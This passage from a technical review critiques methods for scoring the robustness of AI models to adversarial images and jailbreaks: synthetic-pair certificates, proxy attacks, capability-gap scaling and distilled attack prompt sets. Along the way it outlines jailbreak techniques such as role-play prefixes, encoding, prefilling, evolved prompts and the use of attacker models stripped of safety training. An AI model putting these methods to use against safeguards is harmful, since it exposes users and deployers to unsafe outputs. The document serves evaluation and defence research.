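Even if the disputed inequality were true, it would bound only the average margin after every image had been shifted in the same way. But Li and colleagues conclude from it that each individual image or prompt is safe against shifts up to the size of the average score.

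Suppose a test has two prompts, and the target model's margin is always 1 on the first and always 0.02 on the second. The average is 0.51, and the score is 0.64. According to the theorem, both prompts should stay safe under any image change smaller than 0.64. But the second prompt's own score is only 0.025, and averaging it with the first doesn't make it any safer. The theorem excludes prompts that already get a toxic answer with the original image, but it still covers prompts that only just get a safe one.

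The weaker claim made for GREAT Score, about average distances, doesn't follow either. Slight brightening might flip a classifier's labels on half of its images, and slight darkening might flip its labels on the other half. Neither change alone flips more than half of the labels, so the average margin stays well above zero. But an attacker who chooses between brightening and darkening separately for each image flips every label with small changes.

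### Sharper confidence, the same decisions

The guarantee can also be tested without a generator, by lowering the softmax setting called temperature. This pushes the top confidence towards 1 and the others towards 0, without changing which label is on top for any input. At a low enough temperature, the margin on every correctly labelled image is practically 1, which gives a score of about 1.253. The distance to the nearest misclassified image hasn't changed, because the classifier's decisions are the same. The theorem only requires outputs between 0 and 1, and they still are, so it would imply that no change smaller than about 1.253 can flip any correctly labelled image, for any classifier.

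That is false for ordinary classifiers. For the 121-layer ImageNet network above, without masking, Weng and colleagues report that an attack needed an average change of only 0.206 to push correctly labelled photographs into the second most likely class. A sharpened version of the same network would get a "certified" distance about six times as large. This comparison assumes that pixel values span a range of length 1 in both papers. The photographs were real rather than generated, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large gap.

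The Retention Score has the same problem, because a more confident judge raises the score without making any answer harder to turn harmful.

### The evidence on 20 images

Li and colleagues checked the scores empirically. They picked 20 generated CIFAR-10 images at random, computed each one's score, and ran an established attack to find a small change that flips the label. All 20 scores were below the size of the corresponding change. For each of the 17 classifiers, the average score over 500 images was also below the average change the attack needed, both before and after calibration.

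One would see this result whether or not the certificate were valid. The results for all 20 images come from one classifier, which has the highest accuracy under attack of the 17 on the public benchmark. The attack needed an average change of 1.859 to fool it, while no score can exceed 1.253. A constant score of 1.25 would probably have passed on most of the 20 images. A clean record on 20 random images is also statistically compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14%, whereas a certificate shouldn't fail at all.

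The choice of classifiers matters more, because Li and colleagues included only models with some measured resistance to attack. They never tested the bound on undefended classifiers, which tend to give confident outputs even though tiny changes can fool them. Even among the 17 classifiers they tested, calibration brings some scores close to the limit. One has a calibrated score of 1.020, and attacks needed an average change of 1.084 to fool it. Fully sharpening its output would push the score above 1.084 if it labels more than about 87% of the generated images correctly before any attack. That seems likely, since it still labeled 82.2% correctly under an attack with changes of up to 0.5.

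### How large a change of 1.253 is

Suppose someone did find a valid proof. The certificate would still be much too small for the attack that Li and colleagues used to validate Retention-I. In that attack, every colour value may change by up to 16/255 of its range. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the Euclidean norm of the change can reach

$$\frac{16}{255}\times\sqrt{150{,}528}\approx 24.3$$

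That is more than 19 times the maximum possible score, 1.253. Spread evenly over the image, a change of 1.253 comes to 0.0032 per value, less than one of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. An attacker limited to 1.253 could instead use the full 16/255 on at most 398 of the 150,528 values.

*Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) gives the general rule for this kind of mismatch. When the attacker's limit applies to each value separately, a certificate in Euclidean distance is divided by the square root of the number of values. The penalty grows with resolution because the same visible change is a larger Euclidean distance in a bigger picture, while the maximum score stays fixed. On CIFAR-10, where pictures have 3,072 values and attacks typically need changes of between 1 and 2, a maximum of 1.253 is at least a sensible size.

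The attack's success against all three open models doesn't contradict the certificate, because the attack could go far outside the certified region. For the same reason, any agreement between the scores and that attack's results is a correlation and can't confirm the theorem.

An attacker can also change an image in ways that pixel distance describes poorly, such as rotating it or swapping it for another picture. Distance-based threat models miss some changes that preserve an image's meaning, so *Assessing Robustness via Score-Based Adversarial Image Generation* (ICLR 2026) presents a method that generates adversarial images without a distance limit, some of them from scratch.

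### Distance between sentences

Retention-T measures distance between the lists of numbers that its encoder, a language model called BART, produces from text. The certificate would apply to any text that the decoder returns for a point within the score's distance of the original prompt. But a person writing a jailbreak can put three paragraphs of role-play in front of the request, translate it or encode it, and the result may fall outside that distance.

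Attackers send their strings directly to the target model, without using the decoder. In the formula, the target model receives only text that the decoder wrote, and a decoder trained on normal language may turn odd strings into normal sentences. Two strings that the encoder places close together could still get very different answers from the target model, and the certificate doesn't cover strings that the decoder never produces.

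The scores also don't depend on the scale used to measure distances between sentences. Suppose the encoder's outputs were multiplied by ten and the decoder divided them by ten before generating text. The generated sentences, and therefore the answers and scores, would stay the same, but the sentences would be ten times further apart in the encoder's space. LLaVA's Retention-T of 0.342 could be a safe distance on both scales only if it were much smaller than necessary on one of them. Without knowing how far a typical rewording moves a sentence in BART's space, we can't tell whether a distance of 0.342 covers many rewordings or none.

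Li and colleagues acknowledge part of this in their limitations, where they write that a certificate based on the number of changed units would be more valuable against word-level attacks. Other researchers have built guarantees of that sort. *Certifying Robustness Large Language Models via Discrete-Continuous Randomized Smoothing* (ICML 2026) describes certified jailbreak defences as guarantees over an explicitly specified set of changes. It describes earlier ones as working with changes to tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads). Such a guarantee doesn't cover a complete rewrite either, but a defender can at least tell which prompts it covers.

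### Guarantees that do hold

The averaging lemma supports a real certificate if the noise goes directly onto the image. In randomised smoothing, the defender makes many noisy copies of one image, runs the classifier on each, and answers with the label that wins most often. Noise and attack then both act on pixels, so the step that fails for a generator is valid. For noise of size $\sigma$, Cullen and colleagues give the certified distance as

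$$r=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_1)-\Phi^{-1}(p_2)\Big)$$

where $p_1$ is a lower confidence limit on the winner's share of the votes, $p_2$ is an upper limit on the runner-up's share, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and shares of 90% and 10%, the distance is 0.64. This holds with high probability, for that image, and only if the deployed system really does take the vote. A company would have to run every user's input many times, and for a chatbot it would also need a way of voting on free text.

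Sampling can support a different kind of guarantee, closer to what synthetic pairs measure. *Quantifying Risks in Multi-turn Conversation with Large Language Models* (2025) defines a probability distribution over conversations, samples from it, and computes a confidence interval for how often the target model gives a catastrophic answer. The same could be done with paraphrases. If 1,000 independent draws produce no harmful answer, the true rate under that distribution is below 0.3% with 95% confidence, assuming the judge labels the answers correctly. The interval describes ordinary use and doesn't limit how often jailbreaks succeed.

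Cullen and colleagues doubt that even valid certificates provide much security. A certificate gives the distance to the nearest input with a different label, whether or not the current label is right, so an image that has already fooled a classifier can have one too. In their extreme example, a classifier that gives every input the same label with the same confidence gets a certificate everywhere but is useless. For a chatbot plus a judge, the equivalent error is the judge labelling a harmful answer safe, and a certificate would then guarantee that nearby inputs also get the wrong label. They also warn that attackers can use published certificates to narrow their search, and that talk of guarantees may lead users to neglect other defences.

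*Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) defends certification. It argues that resistance to small changes is a minimal requirement for using a model where security matters, and that a proof ends the cycle in which the next attack breaks each new defence. Both points seem right for sound certificates, and Cullen and colleagues accept that a partial improvement is still an improvement. But this argument depends on the bound being true, so it can't extend to GREAT Score or the Retention Score.

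A low score can still be informative. A margin of zero on a synthetic pair means that the judge rated an actual answer as at least as likely to be harmful as safe, which is a reason for concern even without a theorem. A high score, however, comes with no mathematical guarantee of robustness. Cullen and colleagues allow that certificates might help to rank risks as a rule of thumb, though without theoretical backing. A defender could use these scores the same way if their rankings agree with the results of real attacks.

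## How well synthetic-pair scores have tracked attacks

Li and colleagues used their three scores to rank 22 image classifiers, three vision-language models and eight language models, and checked whether these rankings agreed with rankings based on attack results. They designed the scores and also chose the models, attacks and judges for these tests.

### Seventeen classifiers on CIFAR-10

RobustBench, a public benchmark, ranks image classifiers by how many real test images they still label correctly under AutoAttack, a combination of strong white-box and black-box attacks. Li and colleagues took the 17 CIFAR-10 classifiers that kept some accuracy when RobustBench tested them against changes of up to 0.5 in Euclidean distance. They also ran AutoAttack on the 500 generated images they had used for GREAT Score to get a second attack-based ranking.

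GREAT Score had a rank correlation of 0.66 with RobustBench, but only 0.37 with AutoAttack on the generated images. One would expect the opposite, since in the second comparison the score and the attack use the same pictures. (Spearman's formula gives 0.62 and 0.32 when applied to the scores they print, so they may have used slightly different scores for the published coefficients.)

Seventeen models is a small sample, and Fisher's approximation gives a rough idea of the uncertainty. It converts a correlation $r$ into

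$$z=\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

which is roughly normally distributed with a standard error of $1/\sqrt{n-3}$ for $n$ models. For $r = 0.66$, $z$ is 0.80 and the standard error is 0.27, so the 95% interval for $z$ runs from 0.27 to 1.32. Converted back to correlations, that is 0.27 to 0.87. The interval for the other correlation runs from -0.14 to 0.72, so those data are compatible with no relationship at all. The intervals also overlap so much that the gap between 0.66 and 0.37 could be chance.

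The same calculation shows how much an observed rank correlation of 0.8 would tell us for different numbers of models:

| Number of models | 95% interval around an observed 0.8 |
|---|---|
| 3 | None (the standard error is infinite) |
| 5 | -0.28 to 0.99 |
| 8 | 0.22 to 0.96 |
| 17 | 0.52 to 0.92 |
| 33 | 0.63 to 0.90 |

These intervals are probably too narrow, because the formula assumes that the models are independent. Eleven of the 17 classifiers come from just four research groups, and classifiers from one group tend to share training methods. One group's three classifiers rank 1st, 2nd and 4th by GREAT Score but 7th, 13th and 5th on RobustBench. Without them, the correlations rise from 0.62 to 0.81 and from 0.32 to 0.53. Reporting the higher figures would be wrong, because those classifiers were dropped for fitting badly. But a single group's training method can evidently change the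 result a lot, and an evaluator can't know in advance whether the next model will be another exception.

The true correlation may well be higher than 0.37. On the generated images, 13 of the 17 classifiers kept between 84.6% and 90.6% accuracy under AutoAttack. With 500 images, each of these figures has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, so some of the attack-based ranking is noise, which usually lowers a correlation.

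Li and colleagues add that nobody should expect a score to agree perfectly with AutoAttack, because AutoAttack's own rankings vary with the test conditions. Its rankings on real and generated images have a correlation of 0.73, and its rankings on 10,000 real images at permitted distances of 0.3 and 0.7 have a correlation of 0.95. This justifies accepting a correlation below 1, but the score's correlation of 0.37 with AutoAttack is well below both figures.

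They also plot, for 500 images, the share whose score exceeds each distance and the share that AutoAttack fails to flip at that distance. They find that the two curves have similar trends, but this is weak evidence because both curves can only fall as the distance grows.

### Calibration with attack results

The best figures for GREAT Score are 0.90 with RobustBench and 0.69 with AutoAttack on generated images. Both are for the calibrated version, which needs attack results. Li and colleagues got these from the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that flips a label. They then tried temperatures between 0 and 2 in steps of 0.00001 and kept the one whose ranking agreed best with the attack's. They repeated this for four ways of turning a classifier's raw outputs into confidences:

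| Output function | Rank correlation with RobustBench | Rank correlation with AutoAttack on generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, not calibrated | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| Sigmoid, calibrated | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| Softmax, calibrated | -0.50 | -0.53 |
| Softmax followed by sigmoid, calibrated | -0.25 | -0.27 |
| Sigmoid followed by softmax, calibrated | 0.90 | 0.69 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from switching to the function in the last row. Tuning the temperature of the original sigmoid made little difference. Two of the other functions tend to rank the more robust classifiers lower, even with a tuned temperature. All four produce confidences between 0 and 1, so an evaluator without attack results would have no clear reason to prefer the one that worked.

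The 0.90 also comes from the same 17 classifiers used for tuning. I don't think overfitting alone explains it, since all 17 share one temperature, which can't be fitted to each classifier separately.

But they seem to have chosen the output function by how well its scores agreed with the RobustBench and AutoAttack rankings, which they also use to report the result. A proper test would be to choose the function and temperature using some classifiers, then measure the correlation on others.

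Calibration also makes it less clear why a team would need the score. On the generated images, the average change that the Carlini-Wagner attack needed has a rank correlation of 0.85 with AutoAttack, calculated from the published averages, compared with 0.69 for the calibrated score. To predict AutoAttack results on those images, a team would do better to use its Carlini-Wagner results directly. The calibrated score correlates better with RobustBench, at 0.90 compared with 0.75 for the attack. If that advantage held on new classifiers, it would be good evidence that the score adds information.

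This result might not hold up, because calibration narrows the gaps between scores. Nine of the 17 scores lie between 1.199 and 1.216, while those nine classifiers range from 72.9% to 82.3% on RobustBench. Their order by score therefore depends on differences as small as 0.001, measured on 500 images.

### ImageNet and a face service

For the five ImageNet classifiers, the rank correlation between GREAT Score and RobustBench, calculated from the published scores, is 0.8. Li and colleagues report 0.8 in their text but 0.9 in the table caption. The 0.9 is the correlation between GREAT Score and AutoAttack on generated images, so they may have mixed up the two comparisons. The caption also gives 0.872 for AutoAttack against RobustBench, which can't be right because the rank correlation of five untied models is always a multiple of 0.1. The correct value is 0.6.

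With five models, a random order would reach a rank correlation of 0.8 or more about 7% of the time. Three of the five also come from one project and differ mainly in network size. GREAT Score and RobustBench both rank those three by size, so network size alone would have given the same order.

The two rankings also assume different attackers. RobustBench had no Euclidean ranking for ImageNet, so Li and colleagues used one in which the attacker's limit applies to each colour value separately. Agreement across two threat models could mean the score reflects some general quality of a classifier, but it doesn't test whether the score can be read as a distance. For ImageNet they used a softmax, which gave negative correlations on CIFAR-10 even after tuning, so a function that works for one dataset may fail for another.

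They also checked the scores against an attack on only one of the six gender-classification services, DeepFace. The attack was limited to 100 queries per image. Faces without eyeglasses had a higher score than faces with them (0.969 against 0.763) and a higher accuracy under attack (89.0% against 65.8%). Old faces also had a higher score and a higher accuracy under attack than young ones. If the scores were unrelated to accuracy under attack, both comparisons would still agree by chance one time in four.

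### Image attacks on three vision-language models

To validate Retention-I, Li and colleagues attacked MiniGPT-4, LLaVA and InstructBLIP with images that an optimiser had altered to make harmful text more likely. They used the same kinds of portrait and the same judge as for the score, and counted an attack as successful if the answer's Perspective API toxicity rating was above 0.5.

| Face group | MiniGPT-4: score | MiniGPT-4: attack success | InstructBLIP: score | InstructBLIP: attack success | LLaVA: score | LLaVA: attack success |
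|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 0.612 | 40.9% | 0.504 | 49.7% | 0.287 | 58.9% |
| Old | 0.592 | 43.3% | 0.565 | 47.8% | 0.264 | 64.7% |
| Woman | 0.562 | 42.1% | 0.486 | 52.0% | 0.226 | 57.7% |
| Man | 0.544 | 42.6% | 0.497 | 50.4% | 0.197 | 52.2% |
| Average | 0.577 | 42.2% | 0.513 | 50.0% | 0.243 | 58.4% |

(They print an average of 42.49% for MiniGPT-4, but the four groups average 42.24%.)

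Across the three models, the attack success rate falls as the average score rises. Three models can be ordered in six ways, so a score unrelated to attacks would match this order by chance one time in six.

The table also allows a test within each model, which Li and colleagues don't report. If Retention-I measures resistance to image attacks, face groups with higher scores should have lower attack success rates, giving a negative rank correlation. Calculated from the table, the correlation is -0.4 for MiniGPT-4, +0.8 for LLaVA and -1.0 for InstructBLIP. Four groups are too few for any one of these correlations to be strong evidence, and MiniGPT-4's attack success rates differ by little more than two percentage points. LLaVA's differ by more than twelve, but its groups with higher scores tend to have higher attack success rates. Portraits of men have both the lowest score and the lowest attack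 success rate for LLaVA.

Pooling all twelve pairs of figures gives a rank correlation of -0.88, but almost all of it comes from differences between the three models, so there are effectively only three observations.

A toxic answer to an altered portrait also isn't necessarily caused by the alteration. The prompts tend to produce toxic continuations anyway, and Li and colleagues don't report how often each model gave a toxic answer to the unaltered portraits. MiniGPT-4's score is compatible with a failure rate of up to 54% before any attack, which is more than the 42% measured under attack. If many of the failures also occur without an attack, the score and the attack success rate partly measure the same failures, so some agreement between them is automatic. Reporting the increase over the unattacked rate would have avoided this overlap.

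The scores also don't accurately predict attack success rates. A straight line through the averages for MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP gives a rate of about 82% for LLaVA, but the measured rate is 58%.

Li and colleagues ran no attacks on GPT-4V or Gemini Pro Vision. Gemini's four filter settings did score in the expected order on Retention-I, which would happen by chance one time in 24. This is decent evidence that Retention-I detects a filter that blocks prompts, but not that it predicts jailbreak success.

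### Text attacks on the same models

For Retention-T, Li and colleagues used AutoDAN, which evolves jailbreak prompts with a genetic algorithm. They attacked the vision-language models with prompts developed against language models, and counted an attack as successful if the answer contained none of a list of typical refusal phrases. The score used a different judge, which makes this test more independent than the image test, though checking for refusal phrases is a crude way to measure success.

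Models with higher scores again have lower attack success rates. LLaVA has the highest score (0.342) and the lowest success rate (9.4%), followed by MiniGPT-4 (0.207 and 46.1%) and InstructBLIP (0.164 and 84.5%). If the image and text tests were independent, both rankings would match by chance one time in 36.

A further experiment by Li and colleagues adds some support. It compared each vision-language model, given an image of random noise, with the plain language model it was built on. They report only the changes, but subtracting these from the figures above gives approximate values for the plain models, assuming the vision-language figures were the same in both experiments.

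| System | Retention-T | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA's language model | 0.429 | 1.0% |
| LLaVA | 0.342 | 9.4% |
| InstructBLIP's language model | 0.330 | 28.6% |
| MiniGPT-4's language model | 0.209 | 46.3% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.207 | 46.1% |
| InstructBLIP | 0.164 | 84.5% |

The rank correlation across the six systems is -0.94, the best result for any of the three scores. Only the two nearly identical MiniGPT-4 entries are out of order. InstructBLIP has both the largest drop in the score and the largest rise in attack success, 55.9 percentage points. But the six systems are three related pairs, so they provide much less evidence than six unrelated models would.

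Knowing only the base model would also have been enough to put LLaVA first, though not to separate MiniGPT-4 from InstructBLIP. LLaVA was built on a Llama 2 chat model and the other two on versions of Vicuna, and JailbreakBench had found the same split between Vicuna and Llama 2 with its role-play template. Because the attack prompts weren't developed against these models, LLaVA's 9.4% may partly reflect how badly the prompts transferred. An adaptive attack could produce a different order.

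LLaVA is the most vulnerable of the three models to the image attack and the least vulnerable to the text attack, so no single ranking can predict both results. Averaging the two scores would rank LLaVA last, at 0.293, behind InstructBLIP at 0.339, even though InstructBLIP failed against 84.5% of the text attacks. The two scores are also on different scales. MiniGPT-4 has similar attack success rates in both tests, 42% and 46%, but its Retention-I is almost three times its Retention-T.

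### Eight language models and TrustLLM

Li and colleagues report that the GRE Score gives a "consistent ranking" of eight language models compared with TrustLLM's attack-based ranking. In the abstract, they give no correlation coefficient and don't name the models or the attacks. With eight models, even a coefficient of 0.8 would have a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.96.

It also matters which of TrustLLM's rankings the reported match refers to. TrustLLM ranks models on 31 measures, including sycophancy, stereotypes and the leaking of email addresses, and only one of them is resistance to jailbreaks. A match with that measure would be relevant evidence, but a match with an overall trustworthiness ranking would be very weak evidence about attacks.

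The jailbreak measure uses 1,300 prompts, 100 for each of 13 fixed ways of rewriting a harmful request. The attacker doesn't adapt to the model or try again after a refusal. A classifier decides whether each answer is a refusal, and any answer that isn't counts as a successful jailbreak, even if it is useless or harmless. Across 16 models from 2023 and earlier, the refusal rate ranged from 25% for Baichuan-13b to 97% for the largest Llama 2 model.

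Since the GRE Score is also based on refusals, the two measures could agree simply because some models refuse a lot. The four models with the highest refusal rates under jailbreaks (three versions of Llama 2, and ERNIE) also refused 32% to 55% of a set of harmless requests. *TRUSTLLM* concludes that more over-cautious models generally resist jailbreaks better, but the rank correlation in its figures is weak, at 0.35 across all 16 models. GPT-4, for example, refused 91% of the jailbreak prompts but only 8.5% of the harmless ones. Over-refusal might therefore explain part of the GRE Score's agreement with TrustLLM, but probably not all.

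The 16 models' refusal rates on plain harmful requests have a rank correlation of 0.95 with their refusal rates under jailbreaks. The GRE Score would have to predict jailbreak refusals better than this simpler baseline to justify generating synthetic text.

TrustLLM may also no longer separate models well enough to test other scores against. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator TrustLLM Benchmark* (2025) gives results for seven models, including Claude 4 Opus, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their total scores all lie between 0.60 and 0.64, and their safety scores between 0.60 and 0.65. These are averages over several tests, so the models' jailbreak results could still differ more than this. But a ranking based on gaps of 0.01 or 0.02 could easily change on a repeat test, so agreement with it would be weak evidence that synthetic-pair scores predict jailbreak success. Newer models have since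 replaced all seven.

### What the time savings buy

GREAT Score saves the most time. Li and colleagues describe it as roughly 800 to 2,000 times faster than AutoAttack, though their published timings give ratios from about 450 to 1,800. For the top classifier on RobustBench, 500 images take 19 seconds with GREAT Score and about eight and a half hours with AutoAttack. These savings apply to the uncalibrated score. Calibration probably cancels much of the saving, because it requires 200 rounds of optimisation per image, each of which runs the classifier forwards and backwards. A team could calibrate once and reuse the settings for new models, but only testing on classifiers not used in the calibration can show whether that works.

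The savings for the other scores are much smaller:

| Score | Time for the score | Time for the attack | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention-I, InstructBLIP | 106 minutes | 493 minutes | 4.6 times |
| Retention-I, MiniGPT-4 | 43 minutes | 507 minutes | 11.7 times |
| Retention-I, LLaVA | 33 minutes | 1,005 minutes | 30.9 times |
| Retention-T, all three models | 24 to 25 hours | About 49 hours | About 2 times |
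| GRE Score | Not given in the abstract | Not given in the abstract | 5 to 8 times |

Li and colleagues measured the Retention times on four A800 processors. Being twelve or thirty times faster could make a score useful for a first look at many models, even if the ranking is only roughly right. Retention-T seems harder to justify. If the attack's running time grows with the number of requests, a team could attack half as many requests in the time Retention-T takes and measure attack success directly. The three models' attack success rates are so far apart that 30 independently chosen requests per model would have put them in the right order more than 99% of the time. Plain harmful requests are another fast option, and Beyer and colleagues report that these requests can predict attack success rates well even though their own success rate is low.

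## Cheaper predictors that use plain requests, weak attacks or capability

Beyer and colleagues wanted to know which quick tests could replace a long, resource-intensive one. For the long test, they ran six attack methods on 300 harmful requests from AdvBench, with 727 attack prompts per request and more than 7 million attempts in total. Three of the methods search for strings to append to a request, and they supplied 490 of the 727 prompts. Another 112 were templates written by people. The rest came from PAIR, in which one language model repeatedly rewrites a prompt to jailbreak another, and from AutoDAN, for which they used the attacked model to reword the prompts. They counted an attempt as a success only if two separate classifiers both flagged the answer as harmful.

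They report 33 models. Their appendix lists 24 published models from 2023 and 2024, so the total presumably includes versions of Llama 3 8B that they trained themselves. Six of the 24 are versions of Mistral 7B, so the sample has fewer independent models than it appears to.

### Three proxy attacks

The simplest proxy attack is a harmful request sent once, without disguise. In a prefilling attack, the evaluator also supplies the first words of the model's answer. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers before processing it, and an embedding-space attack uses gradients to adjust those numbers directly. No user could type the result, but searching this way is much faster than searching over words.

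| Proxy attack | What the evaluator needs | Time per request | Rank correlation with the six attacks | Model pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | Ability to send prompts | About 1 second | 0.94 | 8.5% |
| Prefilling | Ability to start the answer | About 1 second | 0.79 | 19.5% |
| Embedding-space attack | The model's weights | About 5 seconds | 0.90 | 13.5% |

The six attacks took 1,731 seconds per request. The last column is calculated from Kendall's coefficient, another measure of rank agreement, with ties ignored. Plain requests were the best predictor, but their lead over the embedding-space attack could easily be due to chance, because with 24 models the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.90 runs from 0.78 to 0.96.

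These figures are from the preprint. In the abstract of the later workshop version, Beyer and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.97 (up from 0.94) and a Pearson correlation of 0.86 (down from 0.87), and these later figures are the ones to quote. The two correlations probably come from different proxies. Plain requests had a low Pearson correlation across model families, so the 0.86 is presumably for the embedding-space attack.

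### Why plain requests rank models but don't predict rates

Most of the models answered fewer than 5% of plain requests, but their rates under attack differed widely. If one model answers 1% of plain requests and 30% of attacked ones, and another answers 4% and 80%, the plain rates rank the two models correctly, but an error of one percentage point in a plain rate would change the predicted rate under attack by about 17 points. Among variants of Llama 3 8B, several of which almost never answered a plain request, the Pearson correlation was only 0.62, though plain requests still ranked these models at least as well as the other two proxies did.

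Low rates also make small samples unreliable. If an evaluator sends 50 requests to each of the two hypothetical models, the weaker one has about a 26% chance of showing no more failures than the stronger one. With 300 requests, the chance falls to about 1%. This fits Beyer and colleagues' finding that the embedding-space attack ranked the models better with fewer than 50 requests, while plain requests ranked them better with 50 or more.

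For the same reason, finding no harmful answers gives little information about the true rate. If none of 50 requests gets a harmful answer, the true rate could still be anywhere from 0 to 5.8% (at 95% confidence), which covers nearly the whole range in which most of these models differed. Zero out of 300 lowers the limit to 1%. Beyer and colleagues expect that evaluators will need more requests as models improve. A model that fails on one plain request in a thousand would show no failures in 300 requests 74% of the time. Plain requests are still useful, at least for open models. The eight open models that Maple and colleagues tested in 2026 gave unsafe answers to 11% of plain requests, though the judge they used often flagged safe answers.

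### Following one model through training

Beyer and colleagues also tested whether the proxies can track the progress of safety training. They trained Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers, a defence that disrupts a model's internal state when it begins to produce harmful text, and stopped after different numbers of steps between 1 and 300. At each stopping point, they compared the proxies' success rates with those of the six attacks.

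All three proxies broadly tracked the results of the six attacks. The preprint's text reports significantly higher rank correlations for plain requests than for the other two, but its figure caption describes all three as similarly predictive. A smaller experiment on another defence, continuous adversarial training, also found high correlations for all three, but it had only four checkpoints.

A developer could use this to decide when to stop training, and it takes about five minutes per checkpoint. Ranking checkpoints is easier than comparing unrelated models, though, because if a model's resistance rises steadily during training, the number of steps alone would rank them correctly.

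### What a synthetic-pair score has to beat

If plain requests rank models this well, a synthetic-pair score has to rank them better to justify its generator and extra answers, because it takes more computation. The GRE Score's speed-up is at most 8 times, while plain requests are about 1,700 times faster than Beyer and colleagues' six attacks. Retention-T used 1,000 answers per model, 480 more than an evaluator would need to send every AdvBench request once.

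It isn't clear that the scores are more accurate either. Retention-T's best result matches that of plain requests but comes from far fewer models. Li and colleagues' abstract for the GRE Score includes no comparison with plain requests, which already predict well on TrustLLM's data. A direct comparison would require computing both measures for the same models and checking them against the same attacks.

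The best argument for the scores is that a margin can distinguish between models that never fail. Two models might both refuse all 300 plain requests, while the judge gives one model's answers an average harmful probability of 3% and the other's 0.1%. If that difference reflects the models and not quirks of the judge, it could predict which is easier to jailbreak. But an evaluator can compute margins on answers to plain requests without a generator, so margins on the paraphrases would also have to predict jailbreak success better than those do.

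### Predicting success from a capability gap

Researchers can also predict jailbreak success without testing the target model's safety at all. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, predict the attack success rate from how capable the attacker is compared with the target. Their attackers were language models with the safety training removed, so that the models wouldn't refuse to help. The attackers used four methods that imitate a human tester, with up to 25 attempts for each of 50 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard benchmark. The study covers more than 600 attacker-target pairs and 29 target models, from Llama 2 to o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

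They measure capability by the share of correct answers on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test in subjects from law to physics. If the attacker scores $a$ and the target scores $t$, the capability gap is

$$\delta=\ln\frac{a}{1-a}-\ln\frac{t}{1-t}$$

For each target, they take the best method's success rate for each attacker and fit a straight line to its log-odds:

$$\ln\frac{\text{ASR}}{1-\text{ASR}}=k\,\delta+b$$

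The success rate follows an S-shaped curve. An attacker that scores 62% has a gap of about 0.9 against a target that scores 40%, and about -0.9 against one that scores 80%.

Panfilov and colleagues give the median line as $k = 1.73$ and $b = -0.79$, leaving out four early Llama models that fitted poorly. Taken literally, those values mean that an attacker as capable as its target succeeds on 31% of requests. That conflicts with their table of fits for individual targets, where the median $b$ for the 23 targets other than the outliers is 1.23, which gives 77%. Most likely, -0.79 is the gap at which attacks succeed on half of the requests. The formula's $b$ would then be about 1.37, and equally matched attackers would succeed on 80% of requests. On this reading, the attacker in the example would succeed on about 95% of requests against the weaker target and 45% against the stronger one. Anyone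 reusing the published numbers would need to check which meaning applies, because the literal one gives about 9% for the stronger target.

The curve's $R^2$, the share of the variation that it accounts for, averages about 0.6 across the individual targets, where 1 is a perfect fit. It is lower for the most capable targets: 0.47 for o4-mini, 0.34 for o3-mini, 0.31 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.29 for o3. Newer models have replaced all four, and if this pattern has continued, the curve may fit the newer models no better.

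These fits also use attacks that had already taken place. For a new target, nobody knows $b$ until someone attacks it. Even without the four outliers, $b$ ranges from -1.50 for Llama 3.2 1B to 2.98 for Qwen2.5 32B, so an attacker as capable as its target would succeed on 18% of requests against the first and 95% against the second. The capability gap leaves out this difference between targets, which is what a robustness score is supposed to measure.

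A forecaster can borrow the curve from another model family. Panfilov and colleagues fitted one to the Qwen2.5 models, and it closely matched the success rates against closed reasoning models from OpenAI and Google that were not used in the fit. This is encouraging, but they describe it as the family curve that generalised best, so they singled it out after comparing it with the others. The Llama 3 curve lies further to the right, meaning that an attacker needs a larger advantage for the same success rate. A forecaster would have had no obvious reason to prefer the Qwen2.5 curve before seeing the results.

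The three Llama 2 models and Llama 3 8B are outliers, much harder to jailbreak than their capability suggests. Panfilov and colleagues attribute this to unusually heavy safety training, which also made the Llama 2 models refuse some harmless requests. They note that later Llama models returned to the general trend. When these four models are excluded, a target's MMLU-Pro score predicts the highest success rate against it well, with an $R^2$ of 0.83. But a defence team mainly wants to know whether its own safety training has worked, and capability is a poor predictor for the models where safety training made the most difference.

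To prepare attackers, they removed models' safety training, which changed each model's MMLU-Pro score by at most four percentage points. The curve would therefore predict nearly the same attack success rate for the original model and for a version that answers harmful requests freely. A few dozen plain requests would be enough to distinguish the two.

The capability gap is more useful for judging how a deployed model's risk changes as attackers improve. Averaged over targets, an attacker's success rises almost linearly with its MMLU-Pro score, so a stronger open model increases the risk to systems that haven't changed. The exact success rates depend on the test conditions. Every target received Llama 2's safety instructions, and all the attackers did better on a second set of requests than on HarmBench.

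### One set of attacks for every model

Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak Distillation*, reduce the cost of testing by running the expensive attacks only once. The evaluator then sends the same prompts to every new model:

1. Run several existing attack methods against a few small development models and keep all the prompts they produce.
2. Count how many of the development models each prompt breaks.
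3. Keep the 500 prompts that break the most.
4. Send those 500 to each model under evaluation, and report the share that succeed.

The selection started from 200 HarmBench requests and used four development models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and OLMo 2. On ten other models, the selected prompts succeeded 81.8% of the time on average, compared with 18.4% for plain HarmBench requests and 53.1% for prompts drawn at random from the same pool. Counting successes on the development models is therefore a good way to find prompts that also work on other models.

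A high success rate doesn't make a test better at distinguishing models. Zhang and colleagues counted how many of the 45 pairs of models had attack success rates with non-overlapping 95% intervals. The 500 strongest prompts separated 32 pairs, and the plain requests separated 34. When most prompts break most models, the models' attack success rates can't differ much. A variant that chose the best prompts for each request in turn had a lower success rate, 73.3%, but separated 38 pairs.

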